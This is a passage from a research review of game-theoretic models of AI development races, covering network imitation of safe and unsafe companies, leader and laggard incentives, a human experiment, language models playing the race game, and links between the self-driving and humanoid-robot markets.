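| Late, 0.1 | UNSAFE | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

In the first setting, a hub with 50 links, half of them to safe rivals, earns 1,320 per round if it is safe and 2,846 if it is unsafe. A rival with only two links can't earn more than 151, so small rivals copy the hub whether it is safe or unsafe. Once they have all copied it, a safe hub earns 2,550 because all its rivals are now safe, while an unsafe hub earns only 1,913 because it has no safe rivals left to profit from. If two such hubs then compare totals, the unsafe one copies the safe one, and its followers soon do the same.

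*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) shows this sequence in a simpler social dilemma. In one run, the last uncooperative hub took about 16,000 steps to start cooperating, after which cooperation rose quickly. Each step gave every player one chance on average to copy a neighbour, so players had far more chances than any industry will get.

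At a setback probability of 0.5, a safe hub earns 51 per link and an unsafe hub earns 38.3. Comparing these payoffs is the test for collective preference, whereas imitation on a complete graph follows risk dominance. Uneven networks shrink the dilemma zone because they move the outcome from risk dominance towards collective preference. Differences in hub size weaken this effect. At a setback probability of 0.5, an unsafe hub earns as much as a safe one if it has a third more links. At 0.65, it would need nearly twice as many links as the safe one. This fits the finding that scale-free networks help most in the upper part of the zone, and the runs in which hubs were visibly safer than other teams at setback probabilities of 0.65 and 0.78.

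Clustering probably helps because the small teams that follow a safe hub also race one another. They earn 51 from those races, instead of the 1.8 they would earn from racing unsafe rivals.

In late races, the same process can favour UNSAFE. With an exposure probability of 0.6, a team gains customers when its rival is unsafe. A team always earns more by playing SAFE, but when the setback probability is below about 0.22, all teams would earn more if they all played UNSAFE. This is a social dilemma with the roles of SAFE and UNSAFE swapped, and hubs again favour the action that earns more when every team takes it.

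Above 0.22 that advantage disappears, but an unsafe hub can survive just because it is large. At 0.3, a hub with 50 unsafe followers earns about 45 per round. A safe team with two links earns at most 4, so it copies the hub even though its own choice was better. Masuda makes the general point in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* that hubs succeed because of how often they play rather than how well.

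### A few committed safe teams

If small teams follow hubs, a regulator might need to persuade only a few companies. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by making some teams always play SAFE, whatever they earned, choosing them in order from most to fewest links. In the early dilemma zone, with a setback probability of 0.5, converting the hubs raised safety sharply. Converting the next most connected teams added less, and the effect soon levelled off.

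The researchers then converted the same top tenth of teams in reverse order, with the largest hubs last, and the steep early rise did not appear. On a complete graph, fixing a tenth of all teams on SAFE hardly affected the others. The converted teams' positions in the network therefore matter much more than their number.

At a setback probability of 0.1, teams in an early race do better collectively if they are unsafe. Committed safe teams then hold back useful innovation, but only gradually, because most other teams don't change their behaviour. Within this model, converting a few of the largest hubs to safe development seems a reasonable choice for a regulator who doesn't know how risky an early race is.

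Late races react far more strongly. One committed safe team in the largest hub, or one team in a thousand, was enough to make the whole population safe in most runs. A safe hub earns 2.0 from each unsafe rival, while unsafe teams earn about 0.9 from each other, so the hub is the richest team in its neighbourhood from the start. But the population also becomes safe at a setback probability of 0.1, where the teams would have earned more by staying unsafe, so a single conversion can eliminate innovation that was worth its risks. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that conditional strategies might prevent this, but did not test them.

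The late result also depends heavily on the high exposure probability of 0.6. Without exposure, a safe team earns only 0.6 from each unsafe rival. At a setback probability of 0.6, a committed hub surrounded by unsafe rivals would then initially earn less than any unsafe hub with more than three quarters as many links.

In an early race, a hub committed to safety needs some safe rivals before other teams will copy it. If all 50 of its rivals are unsafe and the setback probability is 0.5, the hub earns 90 per round. An unsafe rival with two links earns 114, because it wins its race against the hub, so it has no reason to switch. With one safe rival among the 50, the hub earns 139, and teams with two links begin to copy it. To earn more than an unsafe hub with 20 links, the safe hub needs 15 safe rivals. In the simulations, some teams are safe from the start because initial strategies are assigned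 at random. In an industry where every team already cuts corners, a single team that switches to safety might not change the others' behavior, however large it is.

*Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) started from a population with no cooperators and let a few appear by mutation. Adding up payoffs still helped cooperation spread, but cooperation spread much less in the version of the game where a cooperator facing a defector earns less than two defectors earn against each other. The early race is of this kind, since a safe team earns 1.8 against an unsafe rival and two unsafe teams earn 38.3 each.

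Subsidising safe hubs did not make up for having too few of them. Cimpeanu and colleagues fixed a random tenth of the hubs on SAFE and gave them either an extra 200 per round, as if they had sped up, or ten million, which made their neighbours certain to copy them. Safety improved only slightly. A likely reason is that the subsidy influences only the hub's direct rivals. A small team that copies a subsidised hub gets no subsidy itself, and it still loses its races against unsafe teams.

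Hubs might also resist bad examples without being fully committed. In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026), players weigh their own information against their neighbours' example. Cooperation spread more easily on uneven networks when players with more links gave more weight to their own information. When only the hubs' weight varied, a large weight helped cooperation most, while a moderate weight hindered it. So a company that is only somewhat independent of its rivals may be a poor substitute for one that has made a firm commitment.

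### Totals or averages?

All these results use each team's total payoff. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide that payoff by the team's number of links, the advantage of scale-free networks nearly vanishes, and the outcomes resemble those on the lattice and the complete graph. In part of the late-race range, where unsafe development is unwelcome, scale-free networks even produce more of it than the other two. The paper mentions this briefly and leaves the details to its supplement, but much of the main finding's practical value depends on it.

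When payoffs are averaged over a team's links, a hub gets no initial advantage from having more of them. At a setback probability of 0.5 in an early race, a safe team with equal numbers of safe and unsafe rivals earns 26.4 per link, and an unsafe team with the same mix earns 56.9, however many links they have. Risk dominance is based on this same comparison, so the original dilemma returns.

Results in other social dilemmas also depend on whether payoffs are added up or averaged. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, explain that when payoffs are added up, everyone plays the same game, but players with more links play it more often. When payoffs are averaged, players in different positions in effect play different games. If all players have the same number of links, as on a lattice, the choice changes only the intensity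 of selection.

Szolnoki and colleagues moved gradually from total to average payoffs. With totals, cooperation prevailed over the whole range they tested, in which exploiting a cooperator yielded up to twice as much as mutual cooperation. With averages, cooperation almost disappeared once exploitation yielded 1.2 times as much. In between, cooperation declined steadily as totals were given less weight. Cooperators still held most of the hubs until totals had no weight at all, but these hubs changed strategy too often to lead the other players to cooperate.

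In the early race, their formula gives a safe hub with 50 links, half of them to safe rivals, a higher score than a typical unsafe team with two links once totals have a weight of about 2.5%. This shows only who copies whom at first. No published simulation of the race covers the intermediate weights.

Totals would also matter less if entering each race had a cost. In Masuda's simulations, two cooperators earn 1 from each other before costs. A charge of 0.24 per link was enough to reverse the direction of imitation, so that hubs copied players with few links, and a charge of 1 eliminated the advantage of uneven networks. The race model includes a cost for safety precautions but none for taking part. If each race cost more than about 26 per round, a safe hub with half its rivals unsafe would lose money on its average link, and further links would add to the loss. That cost is around half of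 what two safe teams earn from each other, which isn't an implausible share for a business that needs its own engineers, data and test vehicles.

Whether to compare firms by total or average profits depends on what they copy. A start-up may adopt a huge company's practices simply because the company is huge, and large total profits also buy staff, computing power and publicity, so totals describe these effects fairly well. But a manager deciding how long to test one product has more reason to look at how similar products fared, and investors compare profits with the capital it took to earn them. A company with ten products also needs something like ten development teams. For decisions about a particular race, averages, or totals minus the cost of taking part, seem closer to the truth. The large benefit in the published simulations is therefore better treated as a favourable case than as a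 forecast.

Varying the strength of links could restore some of the benefit of uneven networks. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) averages payoffs and assumes that success has only a weak effect on copying. Uneven networks are then normally worse for cooperation than even ones, but they become better if links between hubs are weak and links between players with few connections are strong. In an AI race, this would require leading companies to pay less attention to one another than small companies do, which seems unlikely.

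In the model, a team pays for precautions in every race, whereas a company might build one testing system and use it for several products. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, 2019) shows that fixed costs and costs that grow with the number of links can lead to different outcomes on uneven networks. In *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, cooperators on scale-free networks did far better when they spread one fixed cost over all their links. Safe teams in an early race would gain little from spreading the cost, because precautions cost 1 per round and the prize is worth 100. The delay hurts them more. Spreading the cost could matter a good deal in a late race, where two safe teams earn only 1 each after paying for precautions.

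### Does every rival bring another prize?

Each link has its own prize, so a team with 50 rivals can win 50 prizes. That makes sense if the links stand for separate markets. If 50 companies compete for the same contract, there is only one prize, and the standard model with many teams applies. In that model, each additional rival makes safety harder to sustain. The scale-free result, in which more rivals help safety, is therefore relevant to companies active in many markets, but not to a single market with many competitors.

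The model gives all of a team's markets the same prize, length, speed advantage and setback probability. A real company might be in an early race for one product and a late race for another, and SAFE might be collectively preferred in only one of them. The model also assumes that a team can run its fiftieth race as fast as its first, and that a disaster in one race doesn't affect what the team earns in the others.

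Giving each team a single strategy for all its races adds to the influence of hubs. A small rival in one market may copy a hub's conduct that looks successful only because the hub earns so much elsewhere. If the hub could be careful in one race and careless in another, others could learn little about either choice from its total earnings. Teams that decide separately for each race could also respond to each rival individually. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reports that being able to do this increased cooperation among people in fixed networks. The effect would probably be smaller in an early race, where retaliation comes too late.

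The number of firms also matters. Few AI markets have close to 1,000 developers, and a small market may have only one hub. Suppose one company races five others, which don't race each other, with a setback probability of 0.5 and the early payoffs above. If the hub starts unsafe, all five copy it. If the hub starts safe and at least two of the others are safe, the rest become safe. If fewer than two are safe, the hub tends towards UNSAFE. There is no second hub to correct a bad start, so the outcome depends on the first choices of a few companies.

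For the same reason, one should be wary of Cimpeanu and colleagues' suggestion that greater diversity in the network could ease the tensions of a race. When every team is safe, a hub with 50 links earns 25 times as much as a team with two. McAvoy and colleagues find that uneven networks can spread helpful behaviour while a few well-connected players collect most of the gains. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, conclude from simulations of another social dilemma that moderate inequality in links works best. Much stronger evidence would be needed to justify a policy of making the largest developers larger.

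### Real networks and real people

Competition between companies is uneven, but less so than in a scale-free network, where very large hubs are more common. Braha, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2011), in *Corporate Competition*, used business records to map 10,753 US companies and their listed competitors. The average list had about nine names. Most companies had short lists, while a few companies appeared on a great many. Only 40% of the links were mutual. One-way links could strengthen hubs, because small companies would watch them without being watched in return, but the smaller number of very large hubs would weaken this effect. Only 38% of the links joined companies in the same narrowly defined industry, which is another reason to doubt that all of a firm's races are alike.

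No successor to the network race model seems to have been published by late 2026. Fernández Domingos and Han study only pairs of players. *Trust or Check?* (2026) studies users who decide how closely to monitor AI developers. The most similar network model is in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), where attackers and defenders both use AI. Network structure helps defenders form clusters and suppresses persistent attacks, but the model has no prize for finishing first.

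Experiments with people give the strongest reason to doubt that well-connected teams lead the rest, because they can lead only if others copy success. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) analyses two large experiments, one on a lattice of 625 people with four neighbours each and one on a network where the number of neighbours varied. Participants played a repeated social dilemma with all their neighbours. Cooperation started at about 60% and fell to about 35% on both networks.

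*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) offers an explanation. Many people cooperate more when their neighbours have just cooperated, and how much more depends on what they themselves did in the previous round. In simulations that mix such players with some who mostly cooperate and some who mostly defect, the shape of the network does not affect cooperation. If companies respond to their rivals' conduct in this way instead of copying the most profitable ones, a hub's large earnings give it no special power to make others act safely.

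## Who cuts corners, the team ahead or the team behind?

In theory, the team behind has more to gain from cutting corners, and the team ahead cuts them mainly when a rival is close enough to overtake it. The evidence that people behave this way is weaker. Participants in an experimental race responded more clearly to what their rival had just done than to who was ahead.

In 2019, Han and colleagues conjectured that strong teams do extra safety work to protect their lead, while weak teams skimp on safety to catch up. Testing this requires a model with unequal teams, and an older model of that kind already contained part of the answer.

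### Capability and what teams know about it

In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, a team's score is its capability, a random number between 0 and µ, minus its safety level s. Dropping all precautions lowers s from 1 to 0 and adds one point to the score, so µ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. A successful project is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, in which case every team gets 0.

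Suppose each of n teams knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium it chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is x/2. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. With two teams, a slightly lower safety level is equally likely to turn defeat into victory for either of them. But the added risk matters to a team only if it wins, and the strong team wins more often. This supports the 2019 conjecture.

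In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), when capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap between the top two teams and e is the level of enmity. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by overtaking it. The laggard's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. With an enmity of 1, they choose 0.2 and 0. The laggard cuts more corners but doesn't win, so the danger comes from the leader, which gives up just enough safety to stay ahead.

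Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger in the first case because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to face the consequences of its own shortcuts. But they reduce danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

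These results assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a higher score only improves a team's chances. The more luck matters, the less a team gains by cutting safety, and the safer the race usually becomes. Luck also changes how knowing each other's capabilities affects safety. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut safety sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads nearly always decide the race. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge.

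The same paper considers races in which the loser's shortcuts also endanger everyone, for instance because both sides run risky tests. Each team then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. Under the formula for teams that don't know their capabilities, safety is 55% of its level in the basic model if winner and loser contribute equally to the danger and enmity is 0.9.

A team acts on the position it believes it is in. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the 1950s missile race, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal. The United States believed it was behind and sped up instead of giving in. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example is better evidence about haste than about safety, since a country can build missiles quickly without skipping precautions.

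### What a shortcut is worth from in front and from behind

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a front-runner and a laggard who each choose between pausing and racing, where racing trades some safety for a better chance of winning. The figures below are calculated from the paper's formulas, assuming that racing lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 100% to 85%, that the winner takes everything, and that the technological uncertainty parameter is 0.15. The last column is the chance of winning without a disaster.

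| Team's position | Chance of winning if both pause | Chance of winning if it alone races | Chance of winning safely if it alone races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well ahead | 90% | 96% | 82% |
| Level | 50% | 73% | 62% |
| Well behind | 10% | 23% | 20% |

The team ahead has little left to gain and a lot to lose, so it ends up worse off if it alone cuts corners. The team behind doubles its prospects by doing the same. Level teams also gain from cutting corners, so a close race can be dangerous even if neither team is behind.

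The leader's choice changes once the laggard races. A leader with an 80% chance of winning if both pause has no reason to race first, because racing alone would lower its chance of winning safely to 78%. If the laggard races, the leader's chance is 60% if it keeps pausing and 68% if it races too, so it races. A leader with a 90% chance if both pause would do very slightly better by continuing to pause even when the laggard races. The laggard is therefore more likely to start cutting corners, but the leader will follow unless its lead is large.

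### Whether the laggard waits, gambles or gives up

In these models, teams choose their safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that learn during the race. Each state's knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 2 and then to level 3, where the technology is safe and certain to work. Before level 3, a state can wait or deploy what it has. Deploying technology at the limit of its knowledge carries a higher risk of disaster than deploying technology one level below. A disaster reduces both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

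In one example, a deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a deployment one level below that limit has a 1% chance. A state at level 1 can only deploy at its limit. Once it reaches level 2, it can deploy an equally capable system with only a 1% risk. A state that is behind may therefore become more careful as it catches up.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, whether the laggard gambles on unsafe technology depends on its enmity multiplied by how well its basic technology works. When this product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. At intermediate values, the laggard gambles only after catching up, and an even race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. When the product is high, the laggard gambles before catching up, and a race with a clear leader is more dangerous. These results hold for certain ranges of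 the other parameters and describe the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states could do worse.

Leaders sometimes take more risk as well. If a disaster would hurt both states, a leader may deploy early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes one. This motive disappears when a disaster hurts only the state responsible, but numerical examples still show the same pattern, with some gaps between the states safer than others. This second case is the closer comparison to the standard race, in which a setback ruins only the team that suffers it.

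Making a technology safer can also make the laggard less cautious. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard holds back when deploying at the limit of its knowledge carries a disaster risk between about 17% and 20%. Below 17%, both states deploy at their limit, whoever is ahead. A small safety improvement that takes the risk below 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements eventually reduce the total risk, because states already deploying at their limit can't become less cautious.

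### Unequal teams in the standard race

The standard race shows a similar pattern if one team has more capacity. The results below are calculated from the early-race payoffs, not taken from a published simulation. UNSAFE work has its usual speed advantage of 1.5.

Suppose the stronger team is 20% faster than the weaker one when both make the same choice. If both play SAFE, the stronger team takes the whole prize. The weaker team can win only by playing UNSAFE, which moves it 1.5 steps per round against its rival's 1.2. It gains from this at any setback probability below 1. The stronger team must then play UNSAFE too to win the prize. The weaker team no longer wins by cutting corners, but it still earns more from its partly finished products than it would by playing SAFE. If only winners suffer setbacks, it has no reason to stop.

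Two equal teams could stay safe at setback probabilities above 0.67, because each would have half the prize to lose. If one team has slightly more capacity, the weaker team no longer has that half to lose, so it has no reason for restraint.

If the stronger team is twice as fast, it moves two steps per round even when it plays SAFE, which is enough to beat an unsafe rival. It can ignore what the rival does, and SAFE gives it a higher payoff once the setback probability exceeds 0.33, the same threshold above which equal teams would collectively prefer SAFE. So the most dangerous gap in capacity is one that the weaker team can close by cutting corners. Since capacity differs between domains, a company could have a secure lead in autonomous driving but a strong incentive to cut corners in robotics.

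### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han ran such a race with people recruited online, using the usual speed advantage of 1.5. Each participant played one race as a company and could see both players' past actions, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, the race had a 0.2 chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units.

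As in the standard model, players' setback risk rose in proportion to how often they played UNSAFE. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The computer applied the risk only to players who won or tied.

The race ended at random, so moving faster did not shorten it. Speed therefore did not save the time that makes the innovation zone so wide in the standard early race. Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones once the maximum risk exceeds 13%, compared with 33% in the standard model. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each, compared with 6.8 each for two who are always unsafe.

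Participants still chose UNSAFE often. From the second round on, the average rate was 64% in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. This contradicted the preregistered hypothesis that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that many participants opened with UNSAFE and then responded to their rival. Its rate is significantly higher than the others in a simple comparison. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference is not significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

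Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice was the measure of their attitudes to risk, and it failed to predict who cut corners. When Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data, the correlation between the choice and the rate of UNSAFE play was −0.015. The stakes were small. Participants also knew the exact risk, so the experiment can't test another idea in the 2019 agenda, that some teams cut corners because they underestimate the danger.

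### Did falling behind drive unsafe play?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* bases the claim in its title on exploratory regressions. They link a player's choice to the rival's previous action much more firmly than to the player's position in the race. After a round in which both players chose SAFE, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. The p-value for this association is 0.048 if the regression includes the player's first-round choice and 0.113 if it doesn't.

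The pattern also depends on the player's previous choice. After an UNSAFE choice, the association reverses, and a lead is associated with slightly more UNSAFE play. A simpler regression that averages over these situations also shows slightly more UNSAFE play among players who are ahead, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Pham and colleagues report that winners chose UNSAFE 16 percentage points more often than losers. This doesn't show that leading makes people careless, because playing UNSAFE is what moves a player ahead. The same problem affects any attempt to infer the effect of position from these data. A player falls behind only by playing SAFE in a round when the rival plays UNSAFE. A player who then switches to UNSAFE might be trying to catch up or just copying the rival.

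The finding about the rival's action is more robust, but it also depends on the method. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline rate, the rival's previous action was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The strongest predictor was the player's own previous action, and players who had just chosen UNSAFE were less likely to choose it again.

"Drives" is therefore too strong a word. Participants tended to respond to UNSAFE with UNSAFE, and may have been quicker to do so when behind. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start could separate the two explanations.

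### A fourth strategy

Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to these results. It adds a fourth strategy to the standard three, which is to start with UNSAFE and then copy the rival. They call this strategy "conditionally antisocial safe"; a shorter name is "unsafe-first".

An unsafe-first team needs only one UNSAFE round to win the whole prize against an always-safe team, exploiting the same weakness as brief corner-cutting in the standard early race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, it has a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for each team when both always play safe. Unconditional safety is therefore never an equilibrium in this model. Two unsafe-first teams do much worse, because each keeps copying the other's UNSAFE choice until the race ends.

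When an unsafe-first team meets a conditionally safe one, the unsafe-first team plays UNSAFE in the first round while the other plays SAFE, and they swap every round after that. The unsafe-first team is half a step ahead after every odd round and level after every even one. Given the rule for ending the race, it wins outright about 56% of the time and ties otherwise.

The researchers calculated the expected payoff for each pair of strategies, simulating 10,000 races wherever a copying strategy was involved. They then let 100 teams imitate one another under the Fermi rule, with some random switching, and recorded how often the population played UNSAFE in the long run. With strong selection (β = 2), always-unsafe teams dominate when the risk is 10%, and the population plays UNSAFE 99.2% of the time. At 60% risk, unsafe-first teams dominate and the rate is 98.0%. At 90% risk, conditionally safe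 teams dominate and the rate is 1.9%.

To match the much flatter human response, the researchers fixed the rate of random switching at 5% and chose the selection intensity (β) that best matched the participants' median rates. With β at 0.01, a team with 6.8 units would copy the strategy of a team with 59 only 63% of the time.

This fit only weakly supports the model. If payoffs had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common and half of all actions would be UNSAFE, which is not far from the rates in the experiment. The researchers also chose the fourth strategy after seeing the data, and three risk levels provide little data for testing a model. Participants could not imitate successful players, since each played only one race.

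The prediction for the 90% level depends on the assumption that losers never suffer setbacks, which also favours conditional safety in the standard late race. A conditionally safe team that meets an always-unsafe one stays half a step behind, never wins, and so never risks a setback. Over nine rounds it earns 16.6 units, while an always-unsafe team facing another always-unsafe team earns 6.8 on average. If losers also faced setbacks in proportion to their UNSAFE play, the conditionally safe team would average only 3.3 units, and a population of always-unsafe teams would be stable even at the 90% level. The exemption is easier to defend when the danger arises only once a finished system is in use.

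### Language models in the same race

The two-team comparison in the August 2026 study by Pham and colleagues covers seven language models, most of them small versions: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, three Gemini Flash models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself. An eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, served mainly to test whether a model could follow the game.

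The models did not behave alike. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and the human rate was 56%. For five of the models, the study also reports rates over whole races at each maximum risk, based on ten races per figure:

| Model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
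|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5.4-nano is close to the human average, but its games often developed differently. Human games covered all eleven common patterns of moves and positions in the first five rounds, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. The best predictor of a player's next choice was the rival's previous action for people and Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano.

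In the version for three to five teams, the teams furthest ahead share the prize and the other rules stay the same. Only the two small GPT models played the main series of these races. With three, four and five teams, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE in 20% of decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last, which fits the conjecture about laggards. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, with 63% for leaders and 50% for those in last place. The researchers suspect that this reversal is a selection effect, because teams that often choose UNSAFE are more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly varied with position.

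Such descriptions affected the models far more than measured risk attitudes affected people. Replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-taking one raised UNSAFE play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This shows that the models follow instructions about risk, but it is weak evidence about any attitude of their own.

It is also unclear how accurately the models tracked who was ahead, which they would need to do to respond sensibly to being behind. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race and 22% of those that required updating that state after a move.

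When the game was presented as a technology race, the Qwen model never chose UNSAFE at any of the three risk levels. Other stories with identical rules produced UNSAFE rates of up to about 33%. The evolutionary model's rates at the three levels were 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9%. Pham and colleagues warn against concluding that the theory failed at the first two levels and succeeded at the third, because Qwen's figures and the evolutionary model's measure different things.

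The evolutionary figures describe a population of 100 teams after a long period in which successful strategies have spread. The Qwen figure describes the choices of one model playing against a copy of itself, at a setting where it nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Nothing in those races removes a strategy that earns too little. At a maximum risk of 10%, the evolutionary model predicts that other strategies would soon replace a population of always-safe teams, not that those teams would never play SAFE.

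Even the apparent agreement at 90% means little, because the evolutionary population is safe for a specific reason: most teams are conditionally safe and would answer UNSAFE with UNSAFE. A model that plays SAFE against its own copy could be following that strategy or playing SAFE unconditionally, and the races would look identical. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to test each model against rivals that cut corners, calculate what its strategy earns against each, and then let the more successful strategies spread.

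## What ties a race in autonomous driving to a race in robotics?

Companies that build both self-driving cars and humanoid robots use much of the same software, computing power and money for both, so what they do in one race affects the other. There is much less evidence that a failure in one race harms a company in the other. When California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the visible damage was limited to Waymo's driving business.

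Published race models include almost none of the connections between domains. In the network model of Cimpeanu and colleagues, a team's races affect each other only through the team's total payoff and single strategy. A model with one layer per domain could add five ties: shared technology, a shared budget, a shared reputation, firm-wide setbacks and shared rivals.

### Who competes in which race

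Tesla and the Chinese carmaker XPENG are in both races. By July 2026, Tesla had robotaxis in seven US metropolitan areas, one of which still used safety drivers, and was installing the first production lines for its Optimus humanoid, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). XPENG won approval in October to run a demonstration robotaxi service across Guangzhou, according to 黄 (2026) in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布*. XPENG (2026) said in its third-quarter results that it would try out its IRON humanoids in its own stores in early 2027 and launch them for outside business customers in the second quarter.

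Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, entered the robotics race in January 2026, when it announced a $900 million deal to buy Mentee Robotics, which makes humanoid robots (Mobileye, 2026).

Waymo and Zoox develop robotaxis but not humanoids, while Unitree makes robots but not cars. But Alphabet owns both Waymo and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and Amazon owns Zoox, so a modeller has to decide whether the player is the subsidiary, which runs the tests, or the parent, which provides much of the money. The assumption of a company-wide policy fits Tesla better than Alphabet.

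Suppliers also connect the domains. Waymo (2026) built its driving simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds. XPENG sells its technology to other carmakers, and Volkswagen was the first customer for its driving model. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* names Nvidia as the leader in AI chips, though Tesla and XPENG also have their own.

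A company that relies on a supplier's technology may lose access to it. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off rivals' access to its language models and how Google and OpenAI also restrict competing uses. These examples come from software, but a robot maker that relied on a competitor's model could face the same problem.

### What carries over from cars to robots

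In a model with shared technology, each step forward in driving would also move a company a fraction of a step forward in robotics. XPENG is the clearest example. In November 2025, XPENG (2025) presented VLA 2.0, a single AI model that turns camera images directly into actions and can control cars, humanoids and flying cars. The company also uses its Turing chips in both its robotaxi, which has four, and its humanoid, which has three. Tesla uses one computing cluster, Cortex 2, to develop software for both its cars and its robots.

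These companies want investors to see robots as a natural next step, but they also describe difficulties with training data. Elon Musk said on Tesla's third-quarter call that Optimus has no equivalent of the millions of cars that send back driving data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks instead. XPENG's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said on an earnings call that robots need data on touch, pressure and temperature as well as images, according to 孙 (2026) in *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用*.

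Training methods differ too. In September, Mobileye (2026) explained that its humanoid learns new tasks from a few demonstrations, while its driving system trains on large numbers of simulated rare situations. The fraction that carries over is therefore probably well below one. It is probably higher for chips and vision than for hands, which Musk calls the hardest part of Optimus (Teslarati, *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*).

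Safety work may also carry over. Mobileye says that its formal rules for safe driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, provide part of the foundation for safe humanoids. If the same safety methods work for both products, playing SAFE in the second domain costs less. Flaws can carry over too. If one model controls both cars and robots, any fault in it is present in both.

### One budget for two races

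When a company funds both domains from one budget, money it spends on precautions in one is not available for the other. The two also compete for resources more generally. Tesla removed its Model S and Model X production lines to make room for its Optimus robot. Its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.8 billion, more than twice the figure a year earlier and $1.1 billion more than the cash from its operations. XPENG's He Xiaopeng told investors that the company's car business must become profitable and generate cash to secure its investment in "physical AI", XPENG's term for robots and self-driving vehicles.

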